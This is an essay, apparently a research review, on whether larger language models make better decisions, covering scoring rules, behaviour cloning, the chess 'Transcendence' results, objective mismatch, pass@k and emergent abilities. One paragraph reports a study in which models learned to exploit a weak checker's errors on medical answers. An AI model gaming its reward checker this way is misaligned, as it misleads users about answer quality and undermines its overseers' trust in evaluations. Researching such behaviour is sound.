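Cross-entropy loss comes from the same regrets with different weights. Each cost now counts in proportion to 1/(c(1 − c)):

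∫ (c − 0.3) / (c(1 − c)) dc from 0.3 to 0.6 = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) − 0.3 ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.184

The expected loss is 0.795 for the forecast of 0.6 and 0.611 for a perfect forecast of 0.3. The difference is also 0.184. The excess loss that scaling removes is therefore regret, at least for yes-or-no forecasts.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that the weights grow without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. Flores and colleagues show that the weights are spread evenly on a log-odds scale, so costs with odds between 1:100 and 1:10 count as much as costs with odds between 1:10 and 1:1. Cross-entropy therefore gives a lot of weight to decisions that depend on a small probability, such as whether to insure against a rare disaster. This gives some mathematical support to Gwern's point about rare choices.

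A forecast with a lower loss can still lead to a worse decision. Suppose a second forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.1.

| Cost of protection | Best choice | Regret with forecast 0.6 | Regret with forecast 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Pay | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | Don't pay | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Don't pay | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all costs | | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| Excess cross-entropy loss | | 0.184 | 0.154 |

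The forecast of 0.1 is better by both scores, but a shipper who always pays 0.2 for protection should prefer the forecast of 0.6. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives an example in which the two scores, squared error and the logarithmic score, rank two real forecasts differently.

Medical statisticians have similarly objected to averaging over every possible cost, because no doctor deciding on a biopsy would consider most of those costs plausible. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over the plausible range. If that range is 5% to 20%, the forecast of 0.6 in the example has zero regret, while the forecast of 0.1 has an average regret of 0.1.

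The theorem also assumes that somebody uses the forecasts sensibly. Flores and colleagues specify a decision-maker who treats the forecast as the true probability and acts whenever acting is worth the cost. A sceptic can therefore accept the mathematics and still doubt that the network can choose well, because the theorem shows only that a lower loss makes forecasts more useful, on average, to someone who already knows how to choose. And a language model's loss measures forecasts of tokens, so a shipper benefits only if the improvement extends to text about tomorrow's rain.

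### Copying a demonstrator over many steps

Behaviour cloning needs no separate decision rule, because it uses the model's prediction of what an expert would do as the choice. But most tasks involve many choices in a row, which makes this approach difficult.

On a hypothetical courier's route with 100 junctions, a driver earns one point for each junction passed correctly. A clone trained on an expert driver makes a wrong turn at one junction in a thousand. A wrong turn may take it into streets the expert never used, where it has learned nothing and might earn no more points. It could therefore lose 100 points by making a mistake at the first junction, but only 1 at the last. Multiplying each possible loss by 0.001 and adding the results gives a maximum expected loss of about 5 points. For a route ten times as long, the same calculation gives about 500 points, a hundred times as many.

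Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this kind in 2010 and showed that some tasks are this bad. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate it in terms of the horizon H, the number of steps. If a clone's error rate on the expert's own route is ε and each step is worth up to one point, its shortfall can grow as εH². One remedy is to let the clone drive and have the expert label the right turn at every junction it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. With these labels, the shortfall grows only in proportion to H in tasks where a driver can recover from a mistake with little loss.

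Foster and colleagues found that the squared term often disappears without this extra help if the clone learns by minimizing cross-entropy, as language models do. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that

shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest total reward available, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The horizon H affects the bound only through R. If the whole task is worth one point regardless of length, a thousand-step task needs no more demonstrations than a ten-step one, but if every step is worth a point, the bound grows in proportion to H.

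The proof is about whole journeys. The clone and the expert follow the same route until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whichever of them is driving. The total cross-entropy over a journey puts an upper limit on that chance. Ross and Bagnell's bound, which is based on the error rate per step, is still correct for a given rate.

The new bound requires a model that can represent the expert's policy exactly and that uses the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the horizon. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clones' shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

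More data increases n, and a larger network is more likely to be able to represent the expert. But the results only show that scaling can bring a clone up to the level of its demonstrator, who may be no better than the courier firm's drivers.

### Outplaying the teachers

A model trained to imitate people can sometimes do better than everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess. Using about a billion human games from the website Lichess, they trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of the games. The models were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300 and a third from players rated up to 1500.

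Zhang and colleagues then had the models play the chess program Stockfish at three levels. The first two models each reached a rating of around 1500, well above that of any player in their training data, but the third did not exceed its limit of 1500.

The result depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move with the probability it predicted for that move. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely move. Zhang and colleagues proved that in an idealized case, where every expert is equally likely to label each position, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best expert. It plays like a randomly chosen expert, so its average reward is the average for the group.

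Lowering the temperature turns imitation into something like a majority vote. Suppose a player picks the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 plays just as badly. But the best move is the most likely one, so at a temperature near 0 the imitator almost always plays it. A model that imitates several experts can outplay them in the same way if each expert is good at a different part of the game and plays at random elsewhere.

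For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the average move's estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40%. Most of the gain came from a few positions where the model avoided a serious blunder, which fits the idea that some choices matter much more than the rest.

A vote only removes mistakes that differ from one expert to the next. If most experts make the same mistake, a model that follows the vote makes it every time. This is why the courier firm's large model did worse when it always took the likeliest route than when it varied its routes as the drivers did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that lack of variety also held back their third model. In positions common enough to measure, moves were less varied in the games of players rated up to 1500 than in the games of weaker players.

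The experiment weakens the sceptic's case. Zhang and colleagues say they found no new abstract reasoning, "just denoising of errors". That is smoothing, and it produced better decisions than any of the teachers made, so it doesn't follow that a model that only smooths is no better at choosing. But the improvement also needed a low temperature, which is a rule for choosing applied after training. All the chess models were the same size, so the experiment doesn't measure what a larger network would add.

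### More accurate models that control worse

Some robots and game-playing agents use model-based reinforcement learning, in which a network predicts what will happen after each possible action and a separate planner searches those predictions for the most rewarding sequence of actions. This provides a direct test of whether better predictions lead to better choices.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that better prediction often doesn't lead to better decisions. They trained 1,000 predictors for a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, and 2,400 for a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah. Predictors that were more accurate on data from expert performances tended to earn more reward, but accuracy across the full range of possible situations had no clear relationship with reward.

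They also looked for an accurate predictor that would control badly. They started with one that earned a reward of 176 on the pole-balancing task and used a search algorithm to adjust only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, even though its predictions on test data became slightly more accurate. The planned actions looked much the same as before except at one moment, when a small change in the predictions caused the planner to choose a bad action.

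This example proves that accuracy doesn't guarantee good control. But an algorithm had to search for this predictor, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces others like it. The results from the thousands of ordinary predictors are better evidence that the problem arises in practice. Lambert and colleagues did not test whether larger networks reduce the problem.

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) explains how the mismatch can arise. A planner looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward, so it may seek out the few situations in which an accurate predictor is wrong. Another planner, using a much worse predictor, might happen to avoid the situations in which that predictor is wrong. The result about scoring rules doesn't rule this out, because it concerns average regret over the situations in which the loss was measured, and a planner can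 choose which situations to enter.

Only a perfect predictor would leave a planner nothing to exploit, and the available guarantees require something close to perfection. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on how wrong a predictor can be about a policy's return. Part of it is

√2 × γ × R_max × √ε / (1 − γ)²

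where ε is the average excess loss per step, R_max is the largest reward for one step, and γ is how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the highest possible return is 100. To guarantee an error of no more than 1 from this part alone, the excess loss would have to be about five billionths per step. Real errors can be far smaller than the bound, but it shows how little a typical reduction in loss can guarantee.

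Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers with proposed solutions. Many of the solutions train the predictor to get right only what matters for the value of an action. Lambert and colleagues tried a simpler version that gave more weight to situations near the best path, and it helped when data were scarce. These solutions change what the network learns to predict without making it larger.

Predictions of human behaviour have the same problem. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) discusses simulated people that researchers use to train robots. Researchers usually judge these simulations by how closely they resemble real people, which doesn't show how much a robot can learn from them.

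Language models show a milder mismatch between average loss and usefulness. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model produces many answers and a checker keeps the best one. If the model gives a correct answer 1% of the time, 300 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 95% of the time. A model that gives a correct answer once in a million attempts will almost never produce one in 300, even if its average loss is lower because it predicts everything else better.

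Chen and colleagues therefore measured how often a model makes a response from the data at least N times less likely than it should be. They proved that choosing the best of N answers works if and only if this is rare. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, the models' prediction error kept falling during training while this measure sometimes got worse.

They also proved that next-token training tends to improve the measure, and faster than you would expect from the loss. This supports the defenders of scale, but only if the training data already contains good answers and something outside the base model recognizes them.

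### Whether knowing and choosing are separate

In Lambert's experiments, the planner could be replaced without changing the predictor. Much early theory about advanced AI assumed a similar division between how an agent models the world and how it makes decisions. A language model isn't built with that division. The same parameters encode the situation and produce the next token, so when that token is a chess move, the model's prediction is also its policy. A change in how the network represents the board can therefore directly change its move.

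Even when a system has a separate predictor and policy, the two depend on each other, because the policy determines what experience the predictor learns from and the predictor determines which policies look good. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes their training objectives as "neither fully aligned nor fully separable".

Andreas offers a way to look for the division inside a single network. A belief is a part of an agent's internal state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. A desire is a part that carries a lot of information about what the agent will do but doesn't depend on those observations. He warns that the two may be hard to separate in a single large network.

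Andreas's own examples suggest that a partial separation is possible. One neuron could switch a review from praise to complaint, sometimes without changing the product. Andreas also gave a version of GPT-3 a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat correctly predicted they would fall at the same rate. When the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, and then explained why this was wrong.

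The model had learned the relevant physics in both cases, but its prediction depended on whom it was describing. So a knowing-doing gap in a base model can be a correct prediction. A network that has learned that the motorway jams in the rain may still correctly predict "motorway" for a driver with bad habits. More parameters and data could make it better at detecting both the jam and the habit, but it will output "back road" only if its prompt or later training leads it to predict a driver who would take it.

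## The case that decisions need training on outcomes or search

The courier firm's logs of its drivers' choices don't mark short trips as better than long ones. A network that learns to predict those choices has to get that preference from somewhere else. A middle view between the sceptics and the defenders of scale holds that size and data supply knowledge and capacity, but that good choices come from learning from the consequences of actions or from planning, which means working out the consequences before acting. The reinforcement learning researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver mainly defend learning from consequences, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, defends planning.

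### A loss without a goal

Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview (*Richard Sutton*, Patel, 2025) that a language model learns what a person did in some situation, and that nothing in this setup defines the right thing to do. Patel suggested that predicting the next token is itself a goal. Sutton disagreed: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

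The courier's logs show what he means. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the motorway on a wet morning. The drivers took it seven times in ten, so the average cross-entropy loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, and trip times don't appear in it. If the wet motorway took 400 minutes instead of 40 and the drivers kept their habits, the formula would be the same. A larger network might get closer to 0.7, but it wouldn't move the minimum.

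Reinforcement learning uses a different formula. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the objective for language models as

J(θ) = E_(x∼D) [ E_(y∼π_θ(·|x)) [ r ] ]

Here x is a prompt from a set D, y is a response from the model with parameters θ, and r is the reward for that response. Training adjusts θ to make the average reward as high as possible. The courier's reward is minus the minutes taken, so on wet mornings

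J = −40p − 35(1 − p) = −35 − 5p

This is highest at p = 0, where the model always takes the back road.

In practice the model has to try both roads to learn which is faster. A clone that starts at p = 0.7 averages −38.5, so a motorway trip scores 1.5 below average and a back-road trip 3.5 above. Policy-gradient methods, the family of algorithms used on language models, make better-than-average actions more likely, so p falls. But if p starts at 1, every trip scores −40, no trip beats the average, and the model never learns that the back road is faster.

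The same thing happens with language models. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two answers in eight are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero and there is nothing to reinforce. A model that is right 1% of the time produces at least one correct answer in only about 8% of groups of eight.

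Patel argued against Sutton that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right, and training on outcomes can start from there. Sutton rejected this, saying that prior knowledge has to be knowledge of something and that language models have no standard of truth to check it against. His objection is a fair description of pretraining, but it doesn't rule out Patel's proposal, because the later training on outcomes supplies that standard. Sutton also accepted that a system can have a goal in mathematics, which is to find a proof.

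### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but doubt that it can go much further. New theorems and scientific breakthroughs are by definition missing from human data. An agent's own experience can also keep up with its improvement in a way that a fixed dataset can't, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never did.

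Their main recent example is AlphaProof, the first program to achieve a medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, and its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. This is good evidence that experience can add a lot to human data, but weaker evidence against starting with human data, because AlphaProof started with it.

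Silver and Sutton also prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after someone acts on an agent's answer. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep instead of a doctor's opinion of its advice. When a human expert judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton add that an agent trained on human reasoning from 300 years ago might have approached physics in Newtonian terms, and that people got beyond such ideas only by testing them against the world.

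The essay praises AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, for improving with network size as well as with experience and thinking time. On this view, a bigger network still helps with decisions when the data contain the consequences of decisions.

The essay's claim that progress from supervised learning on human data is "demonstrably slowing" looks weaker now than it did in 2025, because the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen much faster since early 2026. Scaling may not be the only cause of that faster fall.

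Sutton has more recently left more room for pretraining. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (Sequoia Capital, 2026), he calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and puts fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". His main complaint there is that their weights stop changing once people start using them. Javed, his co-founder at the new company Oak Lab, says they don't object to any amount of pretraining as long as the model keeps learning afterwards.

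### Planning with a world model

LeCun thinks an agent should mostly work out its actions in advance, using a predictor and a planner like those in model-based reinforcement learning. He calls the predictor a world model in the conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes his design as having a separate module that scores each predicted future. The agent carries out only the first action of the sequence with the best score, then observes the result and plans again.

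If the courier firm decided to save fuel instead of time, it could change the objective and keep the same world model, provided the model also predicted fuel use. A policy trained on trip times would need retraining.

In his lecture slides *World Models* (2026), LeCun contrasts this with agents built on language models, which he says map a situation straight to an action and can't predict the action's effects. He advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning too, except to correct the world model or the module that scores outcomes when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. Silver and Sutton also want agents to plan with world models, so their disagreement with LeCun is about how much an agent should learn from reward.

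LeCun argues that text is the wrong kind of data for learning how the physical world responds to actions. He doesn't object to large amounts of data, and estimates that a four-year-old has received about 110 trillion bytes through the eyes, compared with about 90 trillion in a language model's training text.

His argument applies best to what he calls a "pure LLM", which has no search. He grants that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them. Silver and Sutton note that a language model can read what it has already written, so it can in principle carry out any algorithm in its chain of thought, including a search. This weakens his contrast, because a model with no planner in its architecture could still plan, though their point doesn't show that any particular model does.

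LeCun's alternative, a world model that predicts an abstract summary of the next state instead of every detail, also has difficulties. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), who include LeCun, write that such models' ability to support planning "remains limited". They got much better plans on simple control tasks by changing the representation so that the distance between two states reflected how hard it was to get from one to the other. Accurate prediction alone was not enough for good planning, as with the predictors that Lambert and colleagues trained for a cart and a simulated robot.

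Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the field has no examples of learning a world model and then planning with it, though he expected someone could find a counterexample. His essay with Silver cites one, a program that learned its own model and used it to master Atari games, Go, chess and shogi. Javed makes a narrower claim that is harder to dismiss, that no system yet plans with a model built on abstractions it discovered for itself.

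### Pass@k

The middle view leaves open whether reinforcement learning gives a large base model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use abilities it already had. Yue and colleagues tested this using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

Testers estimate it by sampling n answers to a problem and counting the correct ones, c. The chance that k of those answers, picked at random, include a correct one is

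1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten answers, two of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

One model can have a higher pass@1 than another but a lower pass@256. Suppose a base model solves the first of a test's two problems in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

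| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained further by reinforcement learning. Most of that training rewarded only a correct final answer. With up to 1,024 answers sampled per problem, the trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Tests of code and visual reasoning gave similar results, although most of the starting models in those tests already had some fine-tuning.

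The researchers also ran their own training on a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it along the way:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. Much of the later training seems to have taught the model to solve those particular problems.

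Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked. Code is harder to guess than a number, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

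Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. On 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. On two problems, they also found that the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own most typical answers. They conclude that reinforcement learning made good answers more likely without introducing new ways of reasoning. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning extended the range of problems the small model could solve.

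The claim that training narrows this range has weaker support than the claim that it hardly widens it. Yue and colleagues compared models trained with six reinforcement learning algorithms. On MATH500, a standard mathematics test, all six had a higher pass@256 than the base model, by about one point or less. The base model already solved 96% of the problems.

Pass@256 is also a strange measure of a decision, because it counts one good answer among 255 bad ones as a success. That helps only if something else can pick out the good answer. For an agent that has to act once, the relevant measure is pass@1, which nearly tripled on new problems in the table above. Even if reinforcement learning only selects among abilities the model already has, it greatly improves the model's choices.

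### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would let a model do things its base model can't. They suggest that the number of possible texts is so large that a model has to rely on its pretraining to find any reward, and that this keeps it close to what it already does. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch, so it had no pretrained behavior to stay close to. In one test, letting the model try 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 slightly improved its results when it was tested with many attempts per problem, but the base model still ended up ahead.

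*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a method for extending a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. The method uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved across three families of base models. But the new reasoning patterns came from the teacher, and reinforcement learning consolidated them. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding about learning from a stronger model at least as well as it fits the idea that reward creates abilities.

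Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps, and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole solution about once in 38,000 attempts, so all 256 attempts in a pass@256 test will almost certainly fail. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model will complete the solution in about 37% of attempts. Judged by pass@256, it would have gained a new ability, even though it could already do every step.

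If a larger base model gets each step right 95% of the time, it has a 78% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning would then seem to have selected an ability the base model already had, even though the trained model is the same. Whether reinforcement learning created the ability or selected it would therefore depend on the size of the base model.

### Base-model size and the gains from training

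If reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities that pretraining built, scale contributed more than it would have if reinforcement learning created those abilities. In either case, a larger base model might also make reinforcement learning more effective, because it produces more rewarded answers to learn from. Two studies from 2026 support this.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models on tasks that have no checkable answer, using comparisons between pairs of responses as the reward. The trained model with 0.6 billion parameters beat its own base model in 54.6% of comparisons, not much above the 50% expected by chance. This win rate rose with each increase in model size, reaching 75.2% at 14 billion parameters. Each model competed against its own base, so the trend doesn't only reflect larger models being better to begin with.

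In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), models learned partly from their own checks of their answers. Pass@1 improved at every size. Pass@k improved more for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion improved in pass@k on two tests and got slightly worse on two others. The paper attributes this to larger models being better at spotting errors, which makes the rewards they give themselves more accurate. If so, scale can improve decisions in a way that doesn't show up when a base model only imitates its data.

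These results are evidence that scale affects decisions, but they don't show that scale alone is enough. The gains appeared when researchers trained the models on rewards, and the models were far smaller than frontier systems.

Making a model larger also doesn't correct a bad reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained three sizes of one model, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to give medical answers that a weak automatic checker would approve. A panel of stronger models judged how often the checker gave credit wrongly. At all three sizes, this error rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training as the model learned to exploit the checker's mistakes.

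## What results would count for or against each view

To test these views fairly, an experimenter would train one network design at several sizes on data from one source, give every model the same rule for turning predictions into actions, and measure each model's return. The experimenter would then repeat the comparison after giving every model the same reinforcement learning or the same amount of search. The three readings of the sceptical argument predict different results.

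| Reading | Prediction when size and data grow | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale never improves decisions | The loss falls and the return stays flat | One clean comparison in which a larger model gets a higher return |
| Scale improves decisions up to the level shown in the data | The return rises, then stops at the demonstrators' level | A return that keeps rising with size beyond that level |
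| Scale improves decisions only in combination | The return rises with size only after the experimenter adds reinforcement learning or search | A return that rises with size without any addition |

Defenders of scale predict that the return will keep rising as long as the loss keeps falling on relevant data. It would count against their view if the return failed to rise on many tasks where the loss fell.

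The second stage of the experiment matters most for the third reading. Suppose a small model scores 40 points out of 100 and a large one 41, and after the same reinforcement learning they score 50 and 70. Scale then adds only one point by itself but 20 points when combined with reinforcement learning, as the third reading predicts. If the models instead scored 40 and 60 before reinforcement learning and 50 and 70 after it, scale would add 20 points in both cases, and the third reading would be wrong.

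The experimenter has to decide in advance whether the demonstrators' level means their average or the level of the best one, and whether the rule for choosing actions is part of the model or an addition to it. The chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained outplayed the people they learned from, but only at a low temperature. If the temperature setting is part of the model, that result already exceeds the limit in the second reading. If it is an addition, the result fits the third reading instead. All those models were the same size, so they don't show what scale contributes under either definition.

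Showing that larger models or more data don't raise success rates is also harder than showing that they do. With 100 attempts per model and success rates near 50%, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 14 points between two equally good models. Narrowing that margin to two points takes about 4,800 attempts per model.

### A test from a sceptic

Few sceptics have said which result would change their minds. Thane Ruthenis, who wrote *A Bear Case*, did so in reply to a reader who had found new models increasingly useful for research. Ruthenis said "better conceptual resolution", such as a more accurate understanding of research papers, was the kind of improvement to expect, but admitted not having recorded that expectation beforehand. Ruthenis would worry if language models were "rapidly scaling at autonomous production/modification of new ideas".

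Better conceptual resolution is close to what smoothing means. But Ruthenis also granted that infinitely precise resolution would let language models act and innovate on their own, so the claim is about how quickly different tasks improve. On this account, answering questions about a document improves quickly with resolution, while proving a theorem or picking the next research direction improves slowly. The reader suggested that the apparent slowdown may instead arise because tasks differ by many orders of magnitude in the resolution they need. Once models have enough for most everyday tasks, a further doubling is hard to notice.

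Part of the warning sign has since appeared. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented AI results on ten long-standing open problems. Two months later, the company released results on 372 more, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions. Proving theorems is therefore no longer a good example of something language models are slow to learn.

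The release doesn't show that the model can pick a research direction, because OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems to try. Each result also took about three hours of computation on average, so the release doesn't show how much a larger base model would have achieved without that inference compute.

### What can distort a comparison of sizes

A larger model remembers more of its training text. If that text contains the answers to a test, or published solutions to the game the model is playing, its score can rise with size even if its decisions don't improve. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *How scaling changes model behavior*, most of the surprising new behaviours of large models, such as drawing pictures out of text characters, are likely to resemble examples in their training data. Testers can guard against this by using material written after the models were trained,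 or by changing the rules of a game so that memorized moves fail.

Differences in training can exaggerate the effect of size if the larger model also had newer data or more reinforcement learning. They can also hide the effect, because developers often train small models on the answers of large ones, and a small model may make good decisions only because a larger model produced those answers.

A test's maximum achievable score can hide progress. On MMLU, the exam benchmark on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, random guessing scores 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 looks small, but it cut the distance to 93% from 6.6 points to 2.8. Decision tasks have ceilings as well.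 Once a courier takes the faster road every morning, the regret is zero and a larger model can't reduce it.

Test results are also hard to interpret because a language model has to infer what the tester wants. The blogger nost pointed out in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) that a base model's task is to continue a text, including any mistakes its writer would make. When a larger model scores better, it may be better at the task or at inferring which task the prompt describes. People usually credit the whole gain to improvement at the task. But a larger model might choose the back road more often only because it is better at inferring that the prompt calls for a sensible driver.

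nost compared this with testing an animal by putting food at the end of a maze, which gives the animal a reason to use whatever ability it has. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to fine-tune it on the task. GPT-3, working from examples in its prompt, did about as well on most tasks in OpenAI's comparison as a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. For nost this was evidence that scaling mostly removes noise from abilities that small models already have.

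BERT-Large had an advantage in the comparison because it learned from more examples on many of the tasks. The result could also mean that prompting had revealed only a fraction of what GPT-3 could do, as the essay acknowledges. The essay's forecast that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning looks poor now, although later systems also had training and inference compute that GPT-3 lacked. Fine-tuning every model size in the same way would reduce the remaining measurement problem, but with the added training, a rising return would no longer show what the base models could do by themselves.

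### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets 35% of answers right (0.90^10). A larger model that gets each token right 97% of the time gets 74% of answers right. Extending the example to weaker models shows how misleading the percentage of correct answers can be.

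| Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 97% | 73.7% |

If each row is a model ten times larger than the one above, token accuracy rises steadily with size. But on a test with 100 questions, the first two models would usually get nothing right, and the last two would seem to have gained a new ability.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew wide attention to what they called emergent abilities, where models below a certain scale do no better than chance on a task and larger ones do much better. Many people took these jumps as evidence that scale brings new kinds of ability. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps were often artefacts of the metric, because the same models improved smoothly when the metric gave partial credit. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie,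 Hu and Cho, 2025) reviews later work and suggests that both sides were partly right. Changing the metric sometimes removes the jump, but some jumps remain under every metric that researchers have tried on them.

The reply weakens one argument for scale, since a sudden rise in a score doesn't prove that the model has a new way of doing the task. The rise is still just as valuable. If a parcel arrives only when the courier makes ten correct turns, nine correct turns don't help the customer, and for that customer the larger model is more than twice as good. In decision problems the task usually determines the metric, and a metric that gives partial credit may measure a result that nobody needs.

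Interconnects extends the calculation to 1,000 steps. A model that gets 99.9% of the steps right completes the whole task 36.8% of the time, and one that gets 99.99% right completes it about 90% of the time. The article describes emergent abilities as often gains in robustness more than in raw intelligence. A larger model that made this gain would get a much higher return, which the first reading rules out, even though a sceptic could call the gain smoothing.

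These calculations assume that errors are independent. If a model instead gets every token right in nine answers out of ten and every token wrong in the tenth, it gets 90% of both tokens and answers right. A reader of Interconnects suggested that a model might fail at certain steps because it lacks one particular ability. Making it a little more reliable at everything else would then raise the return only slightly. To tell these cases apart, testers need to record where errors occur as well as how many.

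In the skills model of Michaud and colleagues, sudden gains averaged out to a smooth curve. Here the score jumps even though the underlying improvement is smooth, so a jump is no more reliable than a smooth curve as evidence of what changed inside the model.

### How often task scores follow the loss

A defender of scale might look for tasks on which scores improve predictably as the loss falls. Lourie and colleagues checked how common such tasks are, using an earlier project's results from testing language models on 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its scores, after a simple transformation, lay close to a straight line when plotted against the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, qualified. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, varied too much to follow a line, or jumped suddenly.

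Scale may have helped on more than 39% of the tasks. A task with a sudden jump fails the test of predictability even though larger models do much better on it, and a noisy task may still improve on average. But a score that falls as models grow counts against the view that lower loss always helps.

The trend can also change with the text researchers use to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues plotted test scores against loss for models trained on one of two large text collections, C4 or RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, both groups of models followed the same line when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the choice of text reversed which collection looked better.

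This is likely because RedPajama contains a lot of code, so training on it lowers the loss on code without necessarily helping with conversations. A fall in loss is evidence about a decision only if the loss is measured on text relevant to that decision.
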